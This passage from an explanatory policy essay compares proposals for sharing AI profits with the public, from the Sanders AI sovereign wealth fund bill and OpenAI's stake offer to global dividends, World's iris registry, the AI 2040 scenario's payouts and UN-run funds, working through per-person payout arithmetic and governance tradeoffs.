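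The commission would also appoint people to the companies' boards. Its instructions are to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and "financial solvency", and its board members may pursue these goals even where they conflict with the company's financial interests. The instructions don't include earning a high return. The commission could therefore vote to delay a profitable product that would put many people out of work, which would leave the fund with less to pay out. Sanders would see this as the fund doing its job, but people who had come to rely on a dividend might disagree.

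Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value, minus running costs. The money could go to direct payments, health care, education, housing or a healthy environment. Congress would decide how to divide it, so the bill doesn't guarantee anyone a direct payment.

### OpenAI's fund and its 5% offer

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. It would give "every citizen" a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no investments, according to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left politicians and AI companies to work out where the first money would come from. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes these ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

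By July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the Trump administration a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5% and reports that the company had been discussing the idea with the White House for more than a year. OpenAI would donate the shares, so taxpayers would not have to buy them. Altman wants every leading AI company to do the same, which would keep OpenAI from being at a disadvantage with investors.

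A 5% gift is much smaller than the levy he proposed in 2021. A company worth $1 trillion would give $50 billion once, and the levy would have collected that much in two years.

Somebody also has to pay for the gift. The Economist's *How to share AI riches* (2026) points out that Altman owns no OpenAI shares to donate. Issuing new shares would reduce the stakes of Microsoft and other investors, who may object. The article concludes that a voluntary scheme cannot be both meaningful and painless.

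*OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post responding to the news, calls the offer a bad bargain because 5% will be worth little if the company's predictions are hype, and far too little to make up for the damage if they are right. The second point is persuasive. If OpenAI's profits reached the windfall threshold, the existing federal corporate tax, paid in full, would bring in $269 billion, or about $790 for each of some 340 million Americans. A 5% stake in the after-tax profits would be worth another $51 billion, or about $150 each, so the tax would yield more than five times as much as the stake.

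### Capital accounts and the Trump administration

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in June 2026 that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, many workers would probably need long-term income support. He suggested funding a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. "Universal capital accounts offer another vehicle," he added, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Anthropic has also proposed national wealth funds that own stakes in AI.

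Such accounts would be a form of universal basic capital. The "Trump accounts" for American children work roughly this way. The state puts in some money, the investments grow, and the child can later spend them on college or a pension. A $1,000 deposit at birth that grew by 7% a year would be worth about $3,400 on the child's eighteenth birthday. A later Congress would find it harder to take this money back than to cut a yearly payment. But a clerk who loses her job at 50 needs an income that year, so a new account would help her only if it started with a large sum.

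President Trump surprised the industry in June by supporting public stakes in AI companies. He talked about giving Americans pieces of the companies so that the public "essentially becomes a partner". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, attributes the change partly to pressure from Trump's supporters, many of whom are angry about AI and jobs.

Vice President JD Vance gave a fuller justification later that month, according to the Chinese news item *美国副总统万斯主张以主权财富基金入股AI企业* (Sina, 2026). He said the president favoured buying into large AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. Vance rejected taxing the rich to support the poor because it would leave the poor dependent on the rich. He wanted workers to own shares and have a seat at the negotiating table. Trammell and Ho have a similar concern about people with nothing to withhold. But a stake held by the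 federal government would make workers dependent on the government, and 5% of the votes would not give anyone much influence. Vance's reasoning supports Amodei's accounts better than it supports a state fund.

The administration already owns shares in other industries. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) counts deals with more than two dozen companies. In the best known, the government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which is now worth five times what the government paid. Citizens have no individual claim to that gain. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but an executive order cannot create one, according to Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

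### South Korea and Britain

Governments elsewhere have less access to American AI developers, but some control other things the industry needs. South Korea has the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix. In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the policy chief in the president's office, suggested a "citizen dividend" from the AI industry's excess profits. According to headlines that 鲍 links to, Korean shares fell by as much as 5%, and an official quickly explained that the plan was not a windfall tax on companies. If it isn't a tax, the dividend might have to come from the extra revenue that existing taxes bring in during a boom.

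Britain's bargaining power comes from electricity and land. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the member of parliament Liam Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helped a private company make them. Some companies, including Microsoft, have been offered grid connections as late as 2033, so a faster connection could be worth a lot to a developer, and Byrne's scheme would give the state something in return for it. He also hopes a dividend would make people more willing to accept data centres and use AI at work. The amounts raised would probably be modest, because companies could build in another country if the state asked for too much.

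### Where the plans stand in December 2026

None of these plans is paying anyone yet. The Sanders bill, Senate bill 4825, has one sponsor, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, even though 69% of Americans supported a 50% transfer in the survey described in Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026).

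| Proposal | Source of the money | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's American Equity Fund (2021) | 2.5% a year of large companies' value | Replaced by narrower plans |
| Sanders bill | Half the shares of AI businesses | In committee, with one sponsor |
| OpenAI's fund | Left open, then a reported 1% to 5% of shares | No known agreement since the July talks |
| Amodei's capital accounts | Not settled | An idea without a bill |
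| Trump and Vance's fund | Stakes in AI companies | Support in principle, but no known AI fund |
| South Korea's citizen dividend | Excess profits from AI | An official's suggestion |
| Byrne's British fund | A share of gains that public assets help to create | A politician's suggestion |

### How much each American would get

Senator Bernie Sanders expects his fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for 340 million people.

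The Economist calculated a far smaller figure for a voluntary fund. It assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic would each give 3% of their shares, the middle of the range under discussion. After a decade the fund would hold about $140 billion. Paying out 4% a year would give each American about $20 annually, or closer to $16 before rounding.

| Plan | Size of fund or tax base | Yearly payout | Per American |
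|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | About $1,030 |
| 3% gift from two companies, after ten years | $140 billion | $5.6 billion | About $16 |
| 0.2% yearly levy on AI labs, chipmakers and cloud companies | About $20 trillion | $40 billion | About $120 |

The first two payouts differ by a factor of about 60. Most of the gap comes from the size of the stake, since 50% is nearly 17 times 3%. The Sanders bill also covers many more companies, including chipmakers and data centres. If half of the group is worth $7 trillion, all of it is worth $14 trillion. The Economist's calculation implies that its two companies would together be worth about $4.7 trillion, even after ten years of growth. The rest of the gap comes from the payout rate, which is 5% instead of 4%. How the stake is transferred doesn't directly affect the total. A voluntary gift of half the industry would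 pay as much as the Sanders tax, but no company has offered anything like that.

Rising share prices alone would not close the gap. Anthropic's value rose from nearly $1 trillion in its last private funding round before June to $1.5 trillion at its listing in November. At the listing price, a 3% stake would pay each American about $5 a year. The Economist calculated that even if the two companies became ten or twenty times as valuable, the payment would be a few hundred dollars.

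Sanders's $1,000 has a different problem, which is finding the cash. His bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, and he told reporters that the money would come from company dividends. For the fund to receive $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because the other shareholders are entitled to the same dividend. That is more than twice NVIDIA's yearly operating income at its latest rate, and NVIDIA makes far more than most of the industry. Share buybacks would not help, since a fund that keeps all its shares gets no cash from them. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. At present, the $1,000 is an estimate of each person's share of 5% of the fund's value on paper.

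An actual windfall would provide the cash. If Anthropic alone reached the windfall threshold and paid out everything left after corporate tax, the fund's half would come to $506 billion, or nearly $1,500 per American. A family of four that had bought 100 shares in the offering would lose about $3,750 a year to the transfer and get back about $5,950. It would gain unless it owned more than about 160 shares, which cost around $13,000 in November. Most families would gain from the bill in that case, since so many Americans own no shares.

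Even so, a payment of this size would not replace a wage. Someone who lost a $50,000 job and received $1,500 would recover 3% of the lost pay. National ownership would have to cover several companies with windfall profits, or a much larger share of the economy, before people could live on the payments.

### Can a state regulate a company it owns?

The most common objection is that a government cannot fairly police a company while profiting from its success. DeHaven's criticism of the Sanders plan notes that the government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. If a safety agency delayed a new generation of models and the delay reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, everyone's yearly payment under the Sanders bill would fall by about $100. A president facing an election might therefore prefer that the agency find no problem.

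Part of the conflict already exists, because a government that taxes a company's profits at 21% gains when those profits rise. If the company paid the full rate and distributed the rest of its profit, the government would receive $21 of every $100 without owning any shares. Owning half of the shares, as under the Sanders bill, would nearly triple that to about $60. A gift of 5% of the shares would raise it only to about $25, which by this measure hardly changes the government's interests.

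But a small gift may win a lot of goodwill. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. If voters and politicians thought of themselves as part-owners, they might be slower to break up an AI company, or quicker to rescue it. The Sanders bill bans bailouts from the fund, but it doesn't stop Congress from paying for one out of ordinary taxes.

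David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House head of AI policy, warned that direct ownership would speed up the merging of state and corporate power and could lead to an all-encompassing system of surveillance and social credit, according to 鲍. It is unclear why ownership would be the decisive step. A government could demand people's conversations with an AI by law without owning any shares, and a fund with non-voting shares would have no influence over the company's data. Sacks's concern has more force against the Sanders plan, which would put public representatives on every board.

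Supporters like those board seats most. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues that the seats would let the public block harmful decisions and push for better ones. Wilkins and Tucker likewise see the dispute as one about democracy, and ask whether the public will have any real say while a few companies remake work and public debate. They note that Germany and France own parts of large carmakers, and argue that public stakes have helped keep jobs at home. They also criticise the Trump administration for acquiring its stakes with almost no public discussion.

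Their examples show that part-public companies can function, but not that governments regulate them well. Volkswagen is an awkward case because the German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of its votes, yet it was American regulators who exposed the company's cheating on diesel emissions in 2015. The state's stake may have had nothing to do with that. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, an article on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, also argues that the Norwegian government's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy.

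The same article recommends separating the two goals. A government could tax AI to raise money, and build public AI models if it wanted the technology to develop differently. Regulators would still have some interest in high tax revenue, but no board member would have to represent both the public and the company. However, a tax gives the public no shareholder votes, which would matter in a windfall if a company became powerful enough to resist the state. Holding half of the votes might help, although a company able to ignore tax law could perhaps ignore its shareholders too.

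The Sanders bill could also weaken competition. A fund that owned half of both OpenAI and Anthropic would gain nothing if one took $1 billion of profit from the other. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rivals, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when the fund's representatives at each company have the same goals. OpenAI's 5% scheme has a milder form of this problem, particularly if every leading company joins, but non-voting shares would largely solve it.

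### Owning the wrong companies

A national fund could also end up with shares in companies that never earn the windfall. Electricity changed the whole economy, but The Economist points out that a fund full of electric utilities would have been a poor investment. If competition makes AI cheap, the profits may go to drug companies, banks or robot makers that use it, or customers may get lower prices.

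Under the Sanders bill, the state would take half of every qualifying business, including new ones as they reached $200 million in revenue. It would not have to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would probably own part of the next great AI company. It would still own no part of a drug company that used somebody else's model to develop a cure and kept the profit.

The dividend would fall with the value of the fund, hurting people who had planned around it. If AI shares lost half their value, the payment would drop from about $1,030 to $515, possibly during a recession. Alaska's oil-funded dividend dropped from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in the U.S. Senate bill. Sanders's office argues that companies would bear any losses because the government would pay nothing for the shares. The Treasury would lose no money, but people would still receive smaller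 dividends.

OpenAI's version handles this better, since its fund would own assets across the economy. The Economist also favours a broad index fund, funded by taxes on AI profits or by shares that companies across the AI economy would have to contribute. Spreading the investment reduces the risk of backing the wrong company, but it also reduces the gain if a few AI companies do take a large part of world output. A fund meant to insure against that outcome should probably own more of those companies' shares than an ordinary index fund does.

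Investors would also respond to compulsory transfers. Suppose a venture fund puts $1 million into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail and the tenth returns $12 million, for a profit of $2 million. If the state took half of the successful company and nothing from the failures, the fund would get back $6 million and lose $4 million. Sanders calls his tax "one-time", which is roughly true for existing companies, since investors have already spent the money. But each new company would owe the tax when it grew, so investors would take it into account before investing. A much higher revenue threshold would spare most new companies. OpenAI's gift avoids the problem as long as it stays voluntary and small.

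### Residents and foreigners

The proposals differ on who counts as part of the nation. Altman's blog post proposes a share for adult citizens, while OpenAI's fund would give one to "every citizen". The Sanders bill refers both to payments to "the American people" and to a decent life for everyone in the United States, and leaves the details to Congress. OpenAI's wording would exclude a Filipino nurse who has worked and paid taxes in Chicago for ten years without becoming a citizen, but include an American citizen who has lived in Paris since childhood.

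Altman admitted that a share for every citizen would have "difficult consequences" for immigration policy. People who receive a dividend have a reason to keep newcomers out, because each new recipient makes everyone else's share smaller. The effect would be small at first. If a million more people qualified for the Sanders dividend, everyone else would lose about $3 a year. Voters may still object to people immigrating to collect a cheque. A state could respond by paying anyone who had lived there for, say, five years, including the nurse.

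People in other countries would not benefit from any residence rule. The Sanders bill's opening findings state that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and that its wealth must benefit humanity, but the bill would make payments only within the United States. OpenAI's policy paper also deals mainly with the United States, though it acknowledges that solutions "must ultimately be global", according to The Decoder.

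Defenders can reply that Congress answers to American voters, and that a dividend it might pass is worth more than a worldwide one it would reject. Other governments can set up their own funds. South Korea could draw on its chip companies and Britain on its power grid. But Kenya has much less to bargain with, and if each country shared its AI profits only with its own citizens, most of the money would stay in very few countries.

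Existing foreign investors would be worse off under the Sanders bill. Singapore's GIC, for example, bought shares in Anthropic on behalf of a country that has no comparable company. The bill would halve the claim of every existing shareholder, including GIC, and give the other half to Americans. Bostrom designed his plan for worldwide share ownership partly to prevent this kind of transfer.

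## Every person on Earth gets an equal share

A worldwide dividend would include the people every national plan leaves out, but each person would receive much less. Half of Anthropic's after-tax profit at the windfall threshold would be $506 billion, enough to pay each American nearly $1,500 but each of the world's 8.3 billion people only about $61. A bus driver in Detroit would hardly notice $61, but for someone who lives on $3 a day it would be almost three weeks' income.

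Supporters point out that AI affects people whether or not their country builds it. A bookkeeper in Lima can lose her job to an American AI model, and an accident with a very powerful AI system could harm people everywhere. Peruvians can't vote in U.S. congressional elections, and few own shares in the companies that build AI.

The countries with the most to lose from AI also tend to be the least able to protect themselves, as Anna Yelizarova points out in *The Missing Institution*. She is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing the wealth from AI. Many poor countries grew by making goods for richer ones at low wages. If machines become cheaper than those wages, companies may move production home, and the governments of the countries they leave will collect less tax just as more people need help. Yelizarova cites a 2017 forecast by the accounting firm PwC that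 AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, with only $1.7 trillion of it in the global South outside China. The forecast predates today's language models, so it is a weak guide to the amounts.

An equal share also avoids disputes over who deserves more. Yelizarova bases each person's claim partly on the public data and accumulated human knowledge behind modern AI. That alone would not justify equal payments, because people contributed very unequally. A prolific Wikipedia editor contributed more than a young child, and English speakers as a group contributed far more than Quechua speakers. But nobody could measure the contributions of eight billion people, and everyone is exposed to AI's consequences. Equal division is a reasonable rule when any other division would need a judge trusted by the whole world.

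### The Windfall Trust's global dividend

Yelizarova imagines something like a sovereign wealth fund for all of humanity, which would make regular payments to individuals. She considers several sources of money and finds a weakness in each. The Windfall Clause would need stricter definitions, because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. Companies would find it harder to get around a fund that owned their shares, but the fund would have to obtain the shares early and know which companies would do well.

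Her most unusual idea is to charge the companies that use AI. Developers would refuse to sell their best models to a large company that had automated away much of its workforce unless it paid into the global fund. A bank that replaced 20,000 clerks would owe a contribution for as long as it used the models. The plan depends on developers acting together, because any developer that waived the condition could take the others' customers.

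Governments could also tax capital or the gains from AI and send part of the proceeds abroad. Yelizarova thinks they might do so to keep the economy going if people who had lost their wages stopped buying things. That gives the American government a good reason to support American consumers, but a much weaker reason to support consumers in Malawi, who buy few American goods.

She also suggests a bargain in which AI companies get broad exemptions from copyright law and everyone else gets an income. But novelists and photographers would give up their rights while the whole world shared the payment. Each country also writes its own copyright law, so a company could not make this bargain with the whole world at once.

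The legal claim matters to Yelizarova as much as the money. Alaska's legislature can reduce the state's oil dividend because residents receive it under a state law and don't own any part of the fund. Members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribal nation in North Carolina, have a stronger claim because tribal law protects their dividends. These come from a fund built on casino revenue and amount to between $3,000 and $6,000 twice a year. Yelizarova wants everyone to have a lasting claim of this kind simply because they are human.

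The Cherokee have a government and courts with authority over the fund, but there is no world government or court with authority over a global one. A global fund could register in Switzerland, say, and name everyone as a beneficiary, but the Swiss parliament could then change the rules. Yelizarova acknowledges that the idea needs creative legal work but doesn't say which court would hear a complaint from a farmer who hadn't received her payment.

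### Equal shares or shares by need

Yelizarova would begin with the poorest communities and expand as the fund grew. This makes a large difference while the fund is small. If $506 billion went only to the poorest 800 million people, each would receive about $630, ten times the equal share. Someone living on $3 a day would be nearly 60% better off, compared with 6% under an equal share. In the panel discussion *Why UBI won't save us from AI and what might*, the researcher Caitlin Tulloch says that small payments over long periods are especially good at helping people eat and get health care, which is what a large part of the world needs.

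Paying people according to need requires someone to decide who is poor. Most subsistence farmers have no payslips, and an official who controls the list of recipients can sell places on it. A fund could avoid testing individuals by paying everyone in the thousand poorest districts, but it would then pay some prosperous shopkeepers and miss a destitute family in São Paulo.

Need can also be measured by how much a country loses to automation. An opinion piece in the Ethiopian newspaper Addis Fortune (2025) proposes an International AI Dividend Fund, paid for by a modest levy on the largest AI and cloud companies, that would support the countries hardest hit. The Philippines, with its many call centres, might then come before Burundi, which is much poorer but has few such jobs to lose. The fund would also have to estimate how many jobs had been lost to AI rather than for other reasons, which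 an equal payment would not require.

Paying the poorest people first is probably the best use of a small fund. But if the fund never grew, people in Portugal or Chile would never be paid, and the "equal share" would in practice be aid to the poor. There is a good case for such aid, but voters who had agreed to an equal share might stop supporting it. One compromise would be to credit everyone with the same amount from the first day but pay the poorest first. A person in Portugal would then earn interest on their share until the fund could afford to pay it. This would preserve the principle of equality, but the fund's debt could become very large.

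### Listing everyone once

A fund that pays every person an equal share must be able to check that no one claims more than once. Otherwise a single fraudster could collect thousands of dividends. World, formerly called Worldcoin, is the best-known attempt to build a global register that could prevent this. Its founders, who include Sam Altman, presented it early on as a possible way to distribute a basic income funded by AI.

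To join World, a person looks into a metal sphere called an Orb, which photographs their irises and turns the pattern into a numerical code. The system compares the code with those of existing members. If it finds no match, the person gets a digital identity and, in many countries, some of World's cryptocurrency. The coins are not a claim on the profits of OpenAI or any other AI company, so World has tested a way to register each person once but not a way to pay them from AI profits.

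By November 2025, more than two years after the launch, about 17.5 million people had joined, against a target of one billion. That was roughly 0.2% of the world's population.

Covering everyone would also require extraordinary accuracy. Suppose the system confused two different people only once in a trillion comparisons. Comparing each of 8.3 billion people with all the others takes about 34 billion billion comparisons, so the system would still produce some 34 million false matches. Each time, it would wrongly reject an honest person as already enrolled. A fund would need staff to resolve those cases, many of them hundreds of miles from the nearest office.

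Regulators have objected mainly to how World obtains people's consent. Kenya suspended enrolment in August 2023, after crowds had queued for the coins. In 2025 its High Court ordered World to delete Kenyans' data, finding that the company had not properly assessed the privacy risks and that its payments had undermined consent. Spain ordered a halt in March 2024 after complaints that World had scanned minors and that people could not withdraw. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner called the collection of iris images excessive, and Brazil banned World from paying people for their scans. World says it doesn't keep the images by default and now splits the codes into encrypted pieces so that no single organisation can read them.

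Encryption does not stop payments from influencing people's decisions to be scanned. If a few dollars' worth of coins can distort a poor person's choice, a lifelong income would distort it far more. A global dividend would therefore need other ways to enrol, such as a national identity card or the testimony of neighbours, even though these are easier to cheat. India has registered more than a billion people with fingerprints and iris scans, so large numbers need not prevent enrolment when a state runs it. However, a state that keeps the list can leave its opponents off it. If World kept the list instead, a founder of one of the companies expected to pay for the dividend would have helped to build it.

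### Getting the money to them

The World Bank estimates that about 1.3 billion adults have no account with a bank or a mobile-money service, although most of them own a phone. With mobile money, the fund credits a phone number and a local shopkeeper exchanges the credit for cash. If the shopkeeper charges $1 per withdrawal, someone who collects $61 a year in monthly instalments of about $5 loses a fifth of it to fees. Collecting it once a year would cut the loss to less than 2%, but would not provide the steady income that Tulloch recommends.

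More than a quarter of the world's people are under 18, and World enrols only adults. The Cherokee hold children's dividends in trust until adulthood and often require financial training before they release the money. Payments of $61 a year, invested at 5%, would grow to about $1,700 by a child's eighteenth birthday. The same money would help a malnourished two-year-old more if it bought food now, so a global fund might do better to pay children's carers in the poorest places and use trusts elsewhere. However, carers could spend the money on something else, and trusts could be looted before the children turn 18.

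Governments can take the payments in many ways, such as taxing them, blocking the phone accounts of a disfavoured region, or cutting existing pensions by the same amount. The least visible method is the exchange rate. If a dollar is worth 200 units of the local currency on the street and the central bank forces people to sell theirs for 100, the state has taken half of the dividend without passing a tax.

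A fund could publish what each person should receive, send the money by several routes, and save up the money owed to people it cannot reach, which would include almost everyone in North Korea. Withholding payments from a whole country might put pressure on a corrupt government, but it would hurt the people the government was robbing. Yelizarova argues that people need to understand and trust such a system before it holds much money, which is a good reason to begin with small sums.

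### The dividend in AI 2040

The sums would start small but grow in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group of forecasters, published in July 2026. The group recommends the scenario's policies, known as Plan A, and treats their effects as predictions. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything, and delay its arrival until 2040.

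Most jobs disappear long before then, with only 8% of Americans still employed by 2036 or 2037, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers. Governments limit economic growth to one doubling a year by capping the supply of computing power and making companies buy permits to use it. Fees for these permits and for robots fund the dividend. This avoids the Windfall Clause's problem with hidden profits, because counting the chips in a data centre is easier than tracing income through subsidiaries.

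The payments are very unequal between countries. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes a passage in which most of the fees go to "all American adults". Each receives $45,000 in 2032, $1 million a year by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. The United States also pays about 4 billion adults in other countries an average of $1,200 a year at first and $10,000 by 2035. China gets none of this money because it has a similar boom of its own.

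By 2035, an American receives a hundred times as much as a Nigerian. If the two groups shared the money equally, every adult would get about $73,000. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, gives somewhat different amounts for Americans in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026): $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for a steep fall in prices.

Alexander explains that other countries in the scenario accept the rules on AI in exchange for data centres, access to the models and part of the future wealth. He calls this exchange a nice gesture that "isn't strictly necessary", because those countries can't do much with AI by themselves. A Nigerian could demand the money under Yelizarova's plan, but in the scenario she depends on an American government remaining generous. It is not clear whether the gap between her and an American is a recommendation or only a prediction.

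In the scenario, world output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s and the average person's wealth grows equally fast, partly because of the dividend, according to a footnote that a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project's announcement. This average doesn't show who gained, because it would rise 200-fold even if one person received all of the growth.

Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. The dividend is one of its more feasible parts, since a government could sell permits and pay out the proceeds without a treaty with China. The sales would raise less money if companies could move their chips to a country without permit fees.

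### Dividing up space

The scenario's epilogue is much closer to an equal share for everyone. After 2040, superintelligent machines make it possible to settle other stars, and each living person receives an equal claim to the resources of space. Alexander says the writers moved this out of the main text because they feared auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

In *In Defense of ASI Socialism*, a reader of Guthmann (2026) estimates "extremely roughly" that each person would get a galaxy, a star in the Milky Way and as much of the Sun's energy as an Earth-sized collector could gather. Even the star might take thousands of years to reach, so the reader would let people sell each part separately. Someone who wanted a better life now could keep the solar energy and sell the galaxy to someone who cared about the distant future.

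Critics object that this would make inequality permanent. People who were already rich when AI arrived could buy other people's claims, a possibility acknowledged in the epilogue, and with no wages to earn, the sellers' descendants could never buy them back. The sellers would still be rich by today's standards. But if energy can keep minds running, someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one, and extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra mansions. The prospect might also do harm before 2040, because people who expected their wealth on a certain date to fix their family's position forever would take reckless risks to get rich first and resist any safety measure that delayed their gains.

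Yelizarova describes something similar in Russia after the fall of the Soviet Union, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people knew little about markets and badly needed cash, so they sold the vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a few oligarchs ended up owning the companies. A similar scheme worked better in Czechoslovakia, which she attributes to a public information campaign and a more stable economy.

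A reader in the forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that many claims would be sold, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy them. That depends on the price. Half of the world's claims would cost about $42 trillion at $10,000 each, which is less than a tenth of what everyone on Earth owns today, but eight times what everyone owns at $1 million each. Rich people with safe incomes could wait for the higher price, but the scenario's unequal dividend makes this harder for everyone else. If a Nigerian sold her claim in 2035 for ten years' payments, or $100,000, an American could buy ten such claims with one year's dividend.

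An outright ban on selling, lending or mortgaging the claims would prevent this, but it would also stop an elderly person from exchanging a galaxy she will never see for something she could enjoy. The writers consider milder measures, such as a waiting period before anyone can sell. In the forum discussion, one of them answers a different criticism by saying that the epilogue is only a concrete sketch and that people should mostly leave such questions to wise AI systems. But those systems would still need to know whether the people they served were willing to accept permanent inequality.

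Even a ban might not keep people equal, because owners who invested what their galaxies produced would become richer than those who spent it. *Dos Capital* lists little redistribution as one of the conditions under which such gaps grow without limit. An equal start is worthwhile because it removes the advantage of having been rich in 2040, but removing advantages gained later would require taxes or new distributions.

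Enforcement might make these choices irreversible. The scenario's supplement on space suggests that every probe sent to another star could carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop settlers from seizing other people's property. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea and warns that it could lock in bad rules. If those rules protected property and never allowed redistribution, the descendants of someone who sold a claim cheaply in 2045 might be unable to regain it for billions of years.

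Other readers object to equal shares. One would rather not give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists. Another reader replies that the scenario forbids slavery and torture, and that mutual tolerance worked out better than fighting wars over religion. Any test of belief would also require someone to judge merit, which equal shares were meant to avoid.

### One endowment or a continuing dividend

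Dividing up space would give people a one-time endowment, while Yelizarova's plan would pay them a continuing dividend. The difference is greatest for people not yet born. Suppose a global fund held $8.3 trillion, or $1,000 for each person alive, and could safely pay out 4% a year. About 130 million children are born each year.

| Use of the fund | Someone alive today | A child born next year |
|---|---|---|
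| Pay everything out now | $1,000 once | Nothing, except by inheritance |
| Pay 4% a year to everyone | About $40 a year | About $40 a year |
| Pay 4% a year to newborns only | Nothing | About $2,500 once |

A single payout would leave shares unequal by the second generation, because an only child could inherit two parents' shares while six siblings would each inherit a third of a share. A dividend would give every child a full claim, but each new claim would make the others slightly smaller unless the fund grew. If the fund earned 5% a year and paid out 4%, the remaining 1% would roughly cover the current growth of the world's population.

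Guthmann thinks it "somewhat unjustified" to give people alive today control of all the resources in space, though he would much prefer that to a future in which 10,000 people controlled 90% of them. His own plan would take long-term control of capital away from everyone just before superintelligence arrives and let the AI provide all people with roughly equal lives. This would automatically include later generations, but one reader replied that everyone would then live under a despot nobody could remove.

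AI 2040 suggests a more cautious approach: distribute 10% of space now, another 10% in a century and another 10% in a millennium. This leaves some for later generations and gives people time to correct mistakes. But it also rewards any group that multiplies quickly before the next round, perhaps by copying people, so somebody would have to decide whether a thousand copies of one person count as a thousand people.

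Unlike a dividend, an endowment doesn't require anyone to keep paying. Trammell and Ho describe how taxes sustain themselves within a country, because if one rich citizen cheats, the others' taxes pay for the courts that pursue him. No comparable system would pursue a rich country that stopped contributing to a world dividend. But a Kenyan who owned shares in an American company would still rely on American courts to protect them, so an endowment would reduce her dependence on foreigners but not end it. If the rules also prevented her from selling the shares or leaving them to her children, she would have little more than a dividend.

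A continuing dividend starts slowly if it depends on a fund that must first grow. *The Intelligence Dividend*, by Jason Valenti, a product manager from Pennsylvania, proposes a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on the electricity that large AI data centres use, followed by a share of any windfall. It promises payments to "every citizen", so the plan may not be worldwide. The plan would raise only a few billion dollars in its first decade and, as Valenti admits, would make no payments in that time. If $5 billion were divided among everyone on Earth, each person would get about 60 cents, less than the cost of sending it.

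## The United Nations or another international body receives the money

An international body could pool sums too small to be worth sending to individuals. The $5 billion that would give each person only 60 cents is more than the United Nations' annual regular budget.

Pooled money can also pay for things that nobody would buy alone. Suppose a network of laboratories that detects new epidemics costs $10 billion a year and saves each of the UN's 193 member states $1 billion. Together the members would save $193 billion, but none would build the network alone, because it would spend ten times what it saved. If the $10 billion were instead divided among everyone on Earth, each person would receive about $1.20, and they would not build the network either. The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox cost about $300 million from 1967 onwards and ended a disease that had killed about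 300 million people in the twentieth century.

Supporters of the UN add that nearly every country already belongs to it, and that its agencies deliver food, vaccines and shelter in places where few other organisations work. A new body would have to recruit member countries and set up its own system for delivering aid.

### Owner, trustee or channel

Suppose an international body receives $100 billion a year from AI profits. If it owns the money, it can spend it on its own programmes, such as school meals or epidemic laboratories. If it is a trustee, the money belongs to the world's people, and the body may only invest it and pay it out to them, at about $12 per person a year. If it is a channel, it divides the money among governments, and each government decides how to use its share.

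| Role of the body | Who has the claim | Who decides what to buy | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The body itself | Its governing board | Powerful states steer the spending |
| Trustee | Every person | Each person | People can't enforce their claim |
| Channel | Governments | Each government | Rulers keep the money |

Only an owner can easily pay for the laboratories. A trustee would need a way to register and pay eight billion people, and would face all the difficulties of a global dividend. A channel would be the cheapest to run because it needs little more than a bank account for each of the 193 member states, but a dictator would receive the share meant for the people he rules.

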